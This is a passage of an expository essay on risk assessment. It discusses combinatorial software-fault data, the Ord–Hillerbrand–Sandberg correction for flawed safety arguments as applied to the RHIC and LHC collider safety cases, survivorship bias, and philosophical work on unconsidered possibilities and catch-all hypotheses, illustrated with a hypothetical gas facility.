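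*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide for software testers, combines these results with later ones. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions.

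| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to five | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

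No failure needed more than six conditions. In a separate set of 3,045 flaws that let attackers make a system unavailable, 93% needed only one condition and none needed more than three. These results fit the rough formula, in which larger combinations usually matter less. Checking one condition at a time is still inadequate, because it would have found only 17% of the failures in the network security products.

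Testers can cover combinations with less work than a review team that discusses them one by one, because each test contains many combinations. In one of NIST's examples, an application has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, protocol, processor and database, but 10 tests are enough to try every pair of components together. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but says they can't guarantee finding every defect.

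There is still little evidence from industrial software. Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, applied interaction testing to 37 programs from a train control system, partly because industry had made little use of it. They note that few papers compare how well tests of pairs, triples and larger combinations detect faults. With so few studies, it would be unwise to treat four or six conditions as a universal limit.

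Reports of past failures probably also favour simple ones. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls came with enough information for researchers to count the conditions, and the complicated failures may well have been the hardest to describe. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that bugs with especially complex causes tended to need more conditions, including indirect ones that a tester might not think to reproduce. Some counts may instead be too high, because Kuhn and colleagues could not always tell whether a condition in a browser or server report was necessary.

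The numbers are harder to apply to a chemical plant or a reactor. The counts may be low in software because most decisions in a program depend on few variables. NIST reports that 74% of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software contained one variable and 98% contained three or fewer. A physical plant has no such restriction, since water, heat or an explosion can affect anything nearby. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that their approach may work less well where failures depend on the order of events, as they did at Fukushima.

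A tester must also know which conditions to vary. NASA (2023) examined 55 high-impact software failures in aerospace and found that 40% of the errors came from missing code. If programmers never thought of a situation, testers working from the same list of inputs might not think of it either. Like the HAZOP percentages, the NIST figures count failures without weighting them by how likely or harmful they are.

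For physical systems, the software studies mainly support checking pairs and triples of conditions before larger groups. They don't justify a rule that no accident needs more than six conditions, partly because the count depends on how someone describes the accident. Fukushima involved many failures, but an analyst could reduce its triggers to a huge offshore earthquake and generators within reach of the water. The generators' position was a permanent feature of the plant, so counting it as a condition doesn't make the accident less probable.

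### Faults that go unnoticed

Independent faults are also more likely to overlap the longer each one lasts. Suppose each of two safeguards breaks once every 10 years. If staff notice and repair each fault within a day, both safeguards will be broken on about 1 day in 13 million. If staff can find faults only through yearly tests, carried out at unrelated times for the two safeguards, each fault lasts six months on average. Each safeguard is then broken about 5% of the time, and both are broken on about 1 day in 400. The double failure is more than 30,000 times as likely as with same-day repair, even though each safeguard breaks just as often.

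The chance of an accident also grows with the number of plants. Suppose a combined pathway has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year at one plant. The owner may reasonably consider this small, but a regulator overseeing 500 such plants for 40 years faces about an 18% chance of at least one such accident. If the plants share a design flaw and their risk estimates all wrongly treat the conditions as independent, the error affects all 500 estimates.

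The team at the gas facility therefore doesn't need to examine all 9,880 triples with equal care. It should start with safeguards that share a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew, then look for parts that could damage each other and for faults that nobody would notice until the next test. A combination of brief, visible and independent faults usually adds little to the total, even if the team never thinks of it.

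## Adding the chance of an omission to a risk estimate

The facility's estimate of one in a million per year is right only if the assessment behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out how much the chance of a mistake should add to such an estimate. They were concerned with disasters that could kill billions of people, for which scientists often calculate very low probabilities.

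### From a report's estimate to the full probability

Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument for the estimate is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing each case this way gives

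P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the bar means "given that". The authors of a safety report supply only P(X | A), because they calculate the risk on the assumption that their own reasoning is correct.

Suppose the published estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument behind it looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the published estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be about 99.9% likely that the argument had been flawed.

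A missed pathway is only one way for an argument to fail. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation mistake, because one piece of software produced imperial units and another was written for metric ones. The mistake closest to a missed pathway was in the model for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers understood the relevant physics and knew the stakes were high, but they neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The yield was 15 megatons, when they had expected 4 to 8.

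Nobody has good statistics on how often safety arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Given these figures, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed seems reasonable, or even too low, but the figures come from very different kinds of work. Some errors are also harmless. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

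### A version for missed pathways

Suppose a missed pathway is the only possible flaw in the facility's assessment. If the team missed nothing, the risk is the modelled risk, M. If they missed something, the pathways on their list can still cause harm, so the risk is M plus the probability of harm through whatever they missed. Putting these two cases into the formula gives M + U, as before, with

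omitted risk U = P(something was missed) × P(harm | something was missed),

where "harm" means harm through the missed pathways.

Suppose there is an even chance that the team missed important pathways, and that these would cause a large release with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year if they exist. The omitted risk is then 0.5 × 1 in 100,000, or 5 in a million per year. Adding the modelled risk of 1 in a million gives a total of 6 in a million, which is six times the original estimate but still below the regulator's limit of 10 in a million.

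The two factors have to refer to the same omissions. Judging by the HAZOP studies, nearly every team misses something, so an assessor who counts every omission should set the first factor close to 1. Many of those omissions would be trivial, so the second factor should be lower. If a team is certain to have missed something, and the chance of harm from it is 5 in a million, the omitted risk is the same as with the figures above. An assessor who counts trivial omissions in the first factor but only serious ones in the second will exaggerate the risk.

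The same addition hardly changes a high estimate. If the modelled risk were 10%, adding 5 in a million would raise it to 10.0005%, which is unlikely to change any decision. The correction matters most for very low estimates, and then only if the harm is very large. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the harm is a billion deaths, but not when it is a house fire.

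### Whether doubt could lower the estimate

A flaw in an argument could mean that the true risk is lower than the published figure, so it may seem arbitrary to move the estimate upwards. Rearranging the formula shows when each can happen:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

The estimate rises if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and falls if it is less likely. Ord and colleagues accept that the objection would hold for an arbitrary estimate. For example, if the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the catastrophe given a flawed argument is also 1 in 1,000, an estimate of 10% falls to about 9.99%.

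They reply that a very low estimate can hardly be lowered further. If the published figure is one in a billion and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, allowing for that chance can lower the estimate by at most a tenth of one per cent, but can raise it to as much as a million times the published figure. Very high estimates can hardly be raised, so someone who calculates that an event is 99.9999999% certain should usually lower the figure.

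This reply is less convincing when the published figure is already a worst case. The physicist Adrian Kent stresses the difference between a bound and an estimate in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). A bound of one in a billion means the risk is no higher than that and might be zero. An assessor who adds a correction to a bound should therefore describe the total as a bound too.

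### When a second argument helps

A second argument for safety can make the correction much smaller. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose another argument supports the same conclusion and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the correction falls from one in a million to one in a billion, and the total risk is about 2 in a billion.

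If a tenth of each argument's chance of failure comes from an assumption they share, the probability that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, and the total is about 100 in a billion. The calculation is the same as for two safeguards in the beta-factor model. As with safeguards, adding a third argument that relied on the same assumption would hardly lower the total.

Repeating a calculation can catch arithmetic mistakes, but not a wrong assumption that both calculations use. A second HAZOP team at the facility might share the first team's blind spots, as the eight Indonesian teams did with corrosion. An argument that did not rely on a list of pathways would help more. For instance, if the facility stored too little gas to kill thousands of people, a missed pathway could not cause a disaster on that scale.

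Independence also does not guarantee that the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 in 1,000 if both arguments fail. If two apparently strong reasons for thinking something is safe both turn out to be wrong, it may be more dangerous than previously thought.

### Strangelets and the collider at Brookhaven

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. In 1999, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. They feared that collisions between gold nuclei could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two types found in ordinary matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract and absorb nearby nuclei, growing until it consumed the planet.

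Physicists usually answered such worries by pointing out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and would probably break up in its next collision. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

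They therefore estimated how often two heavy cosmic-ray nuclei of similar energy collide head-on in space, and how many slow strangelets these collisions would produce in 10 billion years. Gas between the stars would stop these strangelets, and some would end up inside newly forming stars. A strangelet that consumed its star would release enough energy to look like an exploding star, or supernova. Astronomers would have noticed if such events had increased the number of supernovae by half, so Dar and colleagues concluded that each RHIC collision had less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. With about 20 billion collisions a year, the risk was below 2 in a billion per year.

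Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their result doesn't support this. A yearly bound of 2 in a billion adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so the Earth's destruction during that period could be very likely without exceeding the bound.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. They write that this would easily overshadow the risk estimate. But 0.3% is the chance of a mistake, not of a catastrophe. For the correction to exceed 2 in a billion, the chance of catastrophe given a mistake would have to be more than about 1 in 1.5 million. It may well be that high, but this can't be inferred from the number of steps.

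*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), which Kent wrote as devil's advocate, identifies two possible flaws in the safety argument based on supernovae. Strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. One made at RHIC could then still start destroying the Earth, while almost all of those made in space would decay before they reached a star. Strangelets might also react harmlessly with hydrogen, which is common in space, but dangerously with the heavier nuclei on Earth. In either case, the normal number of supernovae would be only weak evidence that RHIC is safe.

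In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's own reviewers (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) made a second argument, based on theory, that small strangelets were unlikely to be stable enough to be dangerous and that collisions between heavy nuclei were a poor way to make them. They also used the Moon's survival to calculate bounds on the risk. According to Kent, these ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 over RHIC's planned ten years, depending on the assumptions. If only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold could produce strangelets, the Moon's survival gave no bound.

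The theoretical argument and the evidence from space support each other less than they seem to. Kent notes that physicists need theory to work out what strangelets would do to the Moon or a star, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both arguments. In 2015, he corrected a figure in his own critique that had doubled one of the reviewers' bounds, but the correction made no real difference to his argument.

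### Survivorship in safety records

Suppose a company surveys every gas facility now operating and finds that none has ever had a catastrophic release. If such a release always destroys the facility, this result is no evidence that releases are rare, because the survey could not have included a facility that had one. To avoid this mistake, called survivorship bias, the company would need to count every facility ever built.

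Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found the same bias in arguments from the Earth's long survival. Observers can exist only where no such catastrophe has yet happened, so people on a surviving planet would look back on billions of safe years even if most planets were destroyed quickly.

A simple model shows how strong the bias can be. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) considers a past disaster with probability P and a chance Q that humans would still exist after it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that people who exist will find the disaster in their past:

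PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the answer is about 9%. Someone who took the historical record at face value would therefore think the disaster much less likely than it was. If Q is zero, nobody will find such a disaster in their past, whatever the value of P.

To avoid the bias, Tegmark and Bostrom considered objects whose destruction would not have prevented anyone from observing it. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see many very old stars. The supernova argument already used such evidence, so the bias affects it much less than it affects an argument based on the Earth's survival.

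This evidence can't rule out vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light, without warning, and destroy everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate how often this could happen. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would survive for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen to a planet less than about once in a billion years. Based on the Brookhaven review, they also assumed that natural collisions would cause disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, which would put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

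Their repair also drew criticism. Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the Earth's late formation can't be used to estimate the risk of most catastrophes. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so early-forming and late-forming planets have the same chance of surviving their first 4 billion years. The objection seems weaker against vacuum decay, which would also stop later planets from forming. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes in the first, uses the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent also observes that natural disasters would be only 10 times as frequent as those from colliders on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, which would raise the bound to one in 10 billion per year.

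Both figures are lower than the earlier 2 in a billion. Experts had missed a real flaw in a safety argument, but finding it did not reveal a large danger. The legal scholar Eric Johnson similarly argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that the problems in the RHIC analyses do not imply that the collider was likely to destroy the Earth.

### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

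The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, changed several times before the machine started. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists gave assurances in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might do so if space had extra dimensions. In its 2003 safety report, CERN replied that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but had never observed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned further work.

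The result was Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), which has several layers of argument. They first defend Hawking radiation, since several different derivations predict it and basic quantum principles suggest that such heavy objects should decay. They then suppose that this is wrong and the black holes are stable.

Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also make them, and the Earth or the Sun would stop the charged ones, so the survival of both is evidence that charged black holes are harmless. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, while some of those made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The danger therefore depends on whether black holes can lose their charge without evaporating. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which this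 happens, because the usual way for a black hole to lose charge relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation.

Finally, they suppose that stable, neutral black holes exist anyway, and ask how quickly one could grow. The growth rate depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would change how gravity behaves. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to become dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, dense old stars that astronomers can still observe. These ranges overlap, so at every possible distance at least one argument applies. Giddings and Mangano's assumptions are pessimistic throughout, with the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

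The link between the first two layers strengthens the case, whereas most common causes would weaken it. If a mistake ruled out both Hawking radiation and the loss of charge, the black holes would stay charged, and the evidence from the Earth and the Sun would apply. They could be dangerous only if Hawking radiation failed but they still lost their charge. An assessor therefore has to work out what would happen if a shared assumption were false before deciding whether it matters.

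The same two people also made the calculations for every layer, and one of them, Mangano, worked at CERN. He also co-wrote *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the official report that found no danger. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the report's five authors all belonged to CERN's theory division, and CERN never presented the group as independent. Ellis later called such safety reviews "a foregone conclusion" because he thought the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. He may have been right about the physics, but reviewers who expect to find no danger are less likely to notice a gap.

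Critics also make mistakes, so a claim to have found a flaw needs checking as carefully as the original safety case. In 2008, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a slowly evaporating black hole could release energy at a dangerous rate of about 10¹⁶ watts. Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that he had used a formula where it did not apply, and that the correct figure was about 10⁻⁷ watts. Johnson notes that they answered only some of Plaga's arguments.

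A safety case for one collider also does not automatically cover a more powerful one. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy, and included ways for black holes to form in space that nobody had considered before. This shows that an assessor can miss evidence of safety as well as pathways to harm.

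### The probability of harm if the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues thought Giddings and Mangano's layered case that the LHC was safe was much stronger than any one of its arguments, but they did not think it should settle the question. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues considered it overconfident to assume such a low value without a substantial argument.

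P(X | not A) is the weakest part of their case. They call it the most difficult term to estimate and admit that we have very little idea what its value should be, yet it largely determines the answer. The table shows how it changes a published estimate of one in a billion when the chance of a flaw is fixed at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability of catastrophe |
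|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Someone who learns that a safety argument is flawed should go back to roughly what they would have believed without it. For the LHC, a catastrophe would still require extra dimensions to exist in the right form, and black holes to be stable, lose their charge and grow fast enough. Ord and colleagues do not estimate the probabilities of these conditions. If most of them remained unlikely despite a flaw in one part of the case, the chance of catastrophe could be far below 0.15%.

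Readers raised similar objections in the comments on Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). One pointed out that a flaw in a proof of safety means only that nobody has proved the machine safe. A paper arguing that a pink unicorn will not impale its author does not create a 1 in 10,000 chance of impalement just because 1 in 10,000 papers is wrong. Another objected that both unknown terms are nearly impossible to determine, and that retraction rates are a poor guide to papers as heavily scrutinized as the LHC's. A third parodied the method by calculating the risk that a dropped pencil would turn all matter into pencils, which suggests that the method would forbid everything.

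These comments were informal, but the unicorn objection is a good one. It shows that the chance of a flaw is different from the chance of harm, but not that the formula is wrong. Johnson distinguishes the two when he suggests that the LHC's safety case might have a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error. He uses these figures as an upper limit on the risk, which amounts to assuming that a flawed argument would make disaster certain. The limit is correct if his error rates are, but the actual risk could be many orders of magnitude lower.

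A reader who defended the paper suggested working out what other reasonable theories predict. If those theories also predict a tiny probability of disaster, a mistake in the favoured theory matters little. Giddings and Mangano did much of this work when they asked what would happen if Hawking radiation did not exist.

Uncertainty about P(X | not A) does not justify choosing a low value either. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a flaw would leave almost no danger, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it would make catastrophe 10% likely. The average is still about 1 in 1,000, the value in the original example. The assessor would have to justify the 1% and the 10%, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to such possibilities.

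Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper, which might be flawed too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate then becomes

0.9 × 1 in a billion + 0.1 × 1 in a million,

or about 1 in 10 million. This is a tenth of their corrected figure but still a hundred times the published one. They conclude that even serious doubts about their method should not change its results by more than a factor of ten.

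That calculation allows for doubts about the method but not about its inputs. Someone can accept the formula and still think that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000. The total is then about 2 in a billion, 500 times lower than the original estimate.

An assessor who cannot defend a single value can work backwards from the decision, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. If there is an even chance that the facility's team missed something, the total stays within the regulator's limit as long as P(harm | something was missed) is below 1.8 in 100,000 per year. The shared power supply in the earlier example would add 4 in a million if the team had overlooked it. The missed pathways could therefore include four of that size without breaking the limit, but not five. Engineers can discuss whether five such omissions are plausible more easily than they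 can agree on the probability of an unknown accident.

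## Whether harms nobody has thought of can be given a probability

The correction for missed pathways needs a probability of harm through pathways that nobody has described. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic who would never trust a risk analysis because of the scenarios the analysts had not thought of. They suggested completing the list of scenarios with a category for all "other" scenarios. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, notes that they acknowledged this left the problem of how much probability to give the category. Philosophers have argued about the same problem, which they call the catch-all, since at least 1970.

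### Why a catch-all is hard to test against evidence

Suppose the facility's sensors detect a trace of gas outside the tank. The engineers suspect either corrosion or damage from a dropped load, and give each a 45% probability. They leave 10% for the catch-all, "some other cause". Corrosion would produce this pattern of readings 20% of the time, and a dropped load 5% of the time. To revise the probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the engineers multiply each cause's starting probability by the chance of these readings if that cause is correct, then scale the results to add up to 100%.

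To do this, the engineers need the chance of these readings given "some other cause", which depends on what the other cause is. If the chance is 50%, the probability of the catch-all rises from 10% to about 31%, and that of corrosion ends up at 55%. If the chance is 1%, the catch-all falls to about 1%, and corrosion ends up at 79%. The missing figure therefore changes the probabilities of even the hypotheses that the engineers understand, though not their relative sizes. Corrosion is four times as likely as a dropped load in both cases.

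De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces this complaint through several philosophers. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. Abner Shimony proposed that investigators calculate probabilities only within the set of hypotheses they are studying. On Shimony's view, the facility's assessor could say that overfilling accounts for 40% of the risk from the four listed pathways and warn that the list may be incomplete, but could not give the full probability of a release.

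De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a possibility without being able to describe it. Someone given a wrapped book by a friend who loves experimental literature may be confident that it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without knowing what else it could be. Familiar hypotheses can also be hard to assess. If the friends had never discussed books, the recipient might have no idea whether a novel or a poetry collection was more likely.

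An assessor at the facility knows that the plant is the first of its type, whether the team reviewed start-up and maintenance, and how much gas the tank holds. All of this is evidence about the omitted risk, which might be easier to judge than the frequency of a listed hazard such as a rare earthquake. But the catch-all is probable in de Canson's examples, and it is much harder to tell whether an unlisted disaster has a probability of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The facility's licence could depend on the difference.

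### Expecting surprises because of past ones

The simplest reason to think a list is incomplete is that earlier lists were. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show why people need this kind of reasoning. They model a decision as a tree of possible events and treat unawareness as missing branches. In this model, people believe something if it is true on every branch they consider possible. The facility's team is aware of every branch it considers, so "we have missed a branch" is false on all of them. The team can therefore never believe that its tree is incomplete, however much is missing. Grant and Quiggin note that this result does not hold in a model that separates implicit from explicit knowledge.

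They propose two kinds of inductive support instead. The first comes from a person's own past and supports a claim if the person believes that it was true at some earlier time and does not believe that it was ever false. Anyone who has discovered a new possibility knows that they were once unaware of something. For example, the staff who discovered new hazards while testing the Danish distillation unit had this kind of support for thinking that they were still missing some.

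The second kind of support comes from seeing that other people have overlooked things. In one of Grant and Quiggin's examples, a buyer has overlooked a possible lawsuit against a firm, and the firm's owner has overlooked a possible business opportunity. Each believes that only the other has overlooked something, so both are willing to trade. If they reasoned by induction, each would take the other's oversight as a sign that they might have missed something too.

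These tests are easy to pass. A single past surprise satisfies the first half of the historical test, and the second half is almost impossible to fail because nobody can show that they were ever aware of everything. By this standard, almost everyone has grounds to think they are missing something about almost everything. Grant and Quiggin admit that such reasoning could paralyse people who took it to an extreme.

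Grant and Quiggin therefore suggest that people may ignore unknown possibilities when the rest of a decision is simple enough. Suppose the facility's operators have always learned of new problems at least a day before those problems could cause harm. An operator about to start a one-hour transfer could then assume that the list of hazards is complete for that hour. Grant and Quiggin concede that surprises are still possible under this rule. It also gives little reason to assume that the list is complete for the facility's next 40 years.

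So far, this reasoning supports only a warning. In later work, Grant and Quiggin gave a catch-all a probability based on past experience of limited awareness, as Steele and Stefánsson (2021) note in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Suppose the reviews of 20 earlier gas facilities had missed a serious pathway in 8 cases. An assessor might then estimate a 40% chance that the review of a new facility has missed one. But the assessor would still need the probability of harm from the missed pathways, and discoveries that staff made before anything went wrong do not show how likely harm was. The 20 earlier facilities may also be a poor guide to the first facility of a new type.

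### Unconceived alternatives in science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a related argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of. But Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time equally well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body gathered in its reproductive cells and shaped its offspring. According to Stanford, he never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. If today's scientists are no better at imagining alternatives, ruling out the known ones is weak evidence that a theory is true.

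This applies less to fields that people have explored thoroughly. Some of Stanford's critics reply that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades and with better methods, so nineteenth-century failures are weak evidence against well-tested modern theories. Grant and Quiggin accept that repeated discoveries can bring a person's model of the world closer to the truth. Engineers have used pressure vessels for well over a century, so there are probably fewer undiscovered ways for an ordinary one to burst than for a new type of gas store to leak.

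The knowledge in a well-explored field helps only if the team uses it. The eight Indonesian HAZOP teams, for instance, missed scenarios that experts could derive from a published standard. An assessor should therefore consider hazards that the whole field might have missed separately from known hazards that this team missed.

A theory can also be superseded without having missed a danger. Physicists have replaced Newton's mechanics with more accurate theories, but engineers still use it to design bridges because its errors at that scale are tiny. Stanford's argument is therefore a reason to raise a risk estimate only if an unconceived theory might predict more harm.

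### What to do with old estimates after a discovery

An assessor who expects to discover new pathways also has to decide what should happen to the old estimates when that happens. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called reverse Bayesianism. When people become aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If A and B are old possibilities that can't both be true, P is the old probability and P⁺ is the new one, then

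P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the facility has a release through one of the four listed pathways, the probability of each cause is 40% for overfilling, 30% for corrosion, 20% for a dropped load and 10% for an earthquake. If the team then thinks of an aircraft crash, and judges it as likely to cause a release as the other four together, the rule gives the crash 50% and lowers the others to 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. This seems right, because the possibility of a crash is no reason to revise how likely overfilling is compared with corrosion.

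Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship between them, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed without any irrationality on your part.

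Discovering the shared power supply has the same effect at the facility. The team had thought a release through overfilling was about 1.3 times as likely as one through corrosion. After the discovery, overfilling is almost 15 times as likely, because a power cut disables both safeguards against it but doesn't affect the tank wall. If the team kept the old ratio, it would either underestimate overfilling or greatly overestimate corrosion.

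A defender of the rule could say that the team first became aware of the shared supply, which left the ratios unchanged, and soon afterwards learned something that changed them. Steele and Stefánsson think this second step is artificial, because it would be a spontaneous change of mind that is hard to justify. A defender could also say that the team was only correcting careless reasoning, since it already had the wiring diagrams. Steele and Stefánsson answer a similar objection by saying that the new idea can be a necessary link in an inference, even if a person already had most of what the inference required.

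They also consider a weaker rule, under which the old probabilities still hold on the condition that one of the old possibilities is true. This rule has the same problem whenever a discovery divides old possibilities into finer ones, as the power supply divides overfillings into those with and without electricity. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs to keep fixed when awareness grows. After a discovery, a risk assessor may therefore need to do more than add a term to the sum. A pathway like the aircraft crash may not change the other estimates, but after finding the shared supply the team should check every estimate that assumes two safeguards are independent.

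Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, even though they can't predict which ones. In the 1920s, conservationists in Australia released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth succeeded, but some other species that people introduced to control pests there turned out badly. A conservationist who knows this history can expect a new introduction to have effects that nobody has listed. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point about plans to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

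At the facility, an assessor who expected this kind of discovery could advise the company to fill the tank only partly in its first year. The assessor would not need to describe what might go wrong or give it a precise probability.

### Whether every assessment needs a catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson include a catch-all for "all other possibilities" only for people who suspect that they have left something out. They doubt that it makes sense to include one for everybody. "All other possibilities" has a clear meaning only in relation to a complete set of possibilities, which nobody with limited awareness can survey.

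De Canson replies in *On Algebra Relativisation* that leaving out the catch-all has an absurd consequence. The probabilities of all the possibilities in a model must add up to 1, so someone whose model includes only two film genres, comedy and thriller, must be certain that tonight's film is one or the other, and should be willing to bet their life on it. The facility's team would likewise have to bet their lives that any release would come through one of the four listed pathways. Few engineers would take that bet, which suggests that they already give some probability to an unlisted pathway, even when they are not thinking about it. De Canson makes an exception for people who positively believe that nothing else is possible.

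In her view, ordinary Bayesian methods can represent new awareness as a finer division of old possibilities. Before hearing of short stories, the recipient of the wrapped book divides books into novels, poetry and other. Afterwards, the recipient splits "other" into short stories and the rest. The old categories all remain, and no possibility is added outside them.

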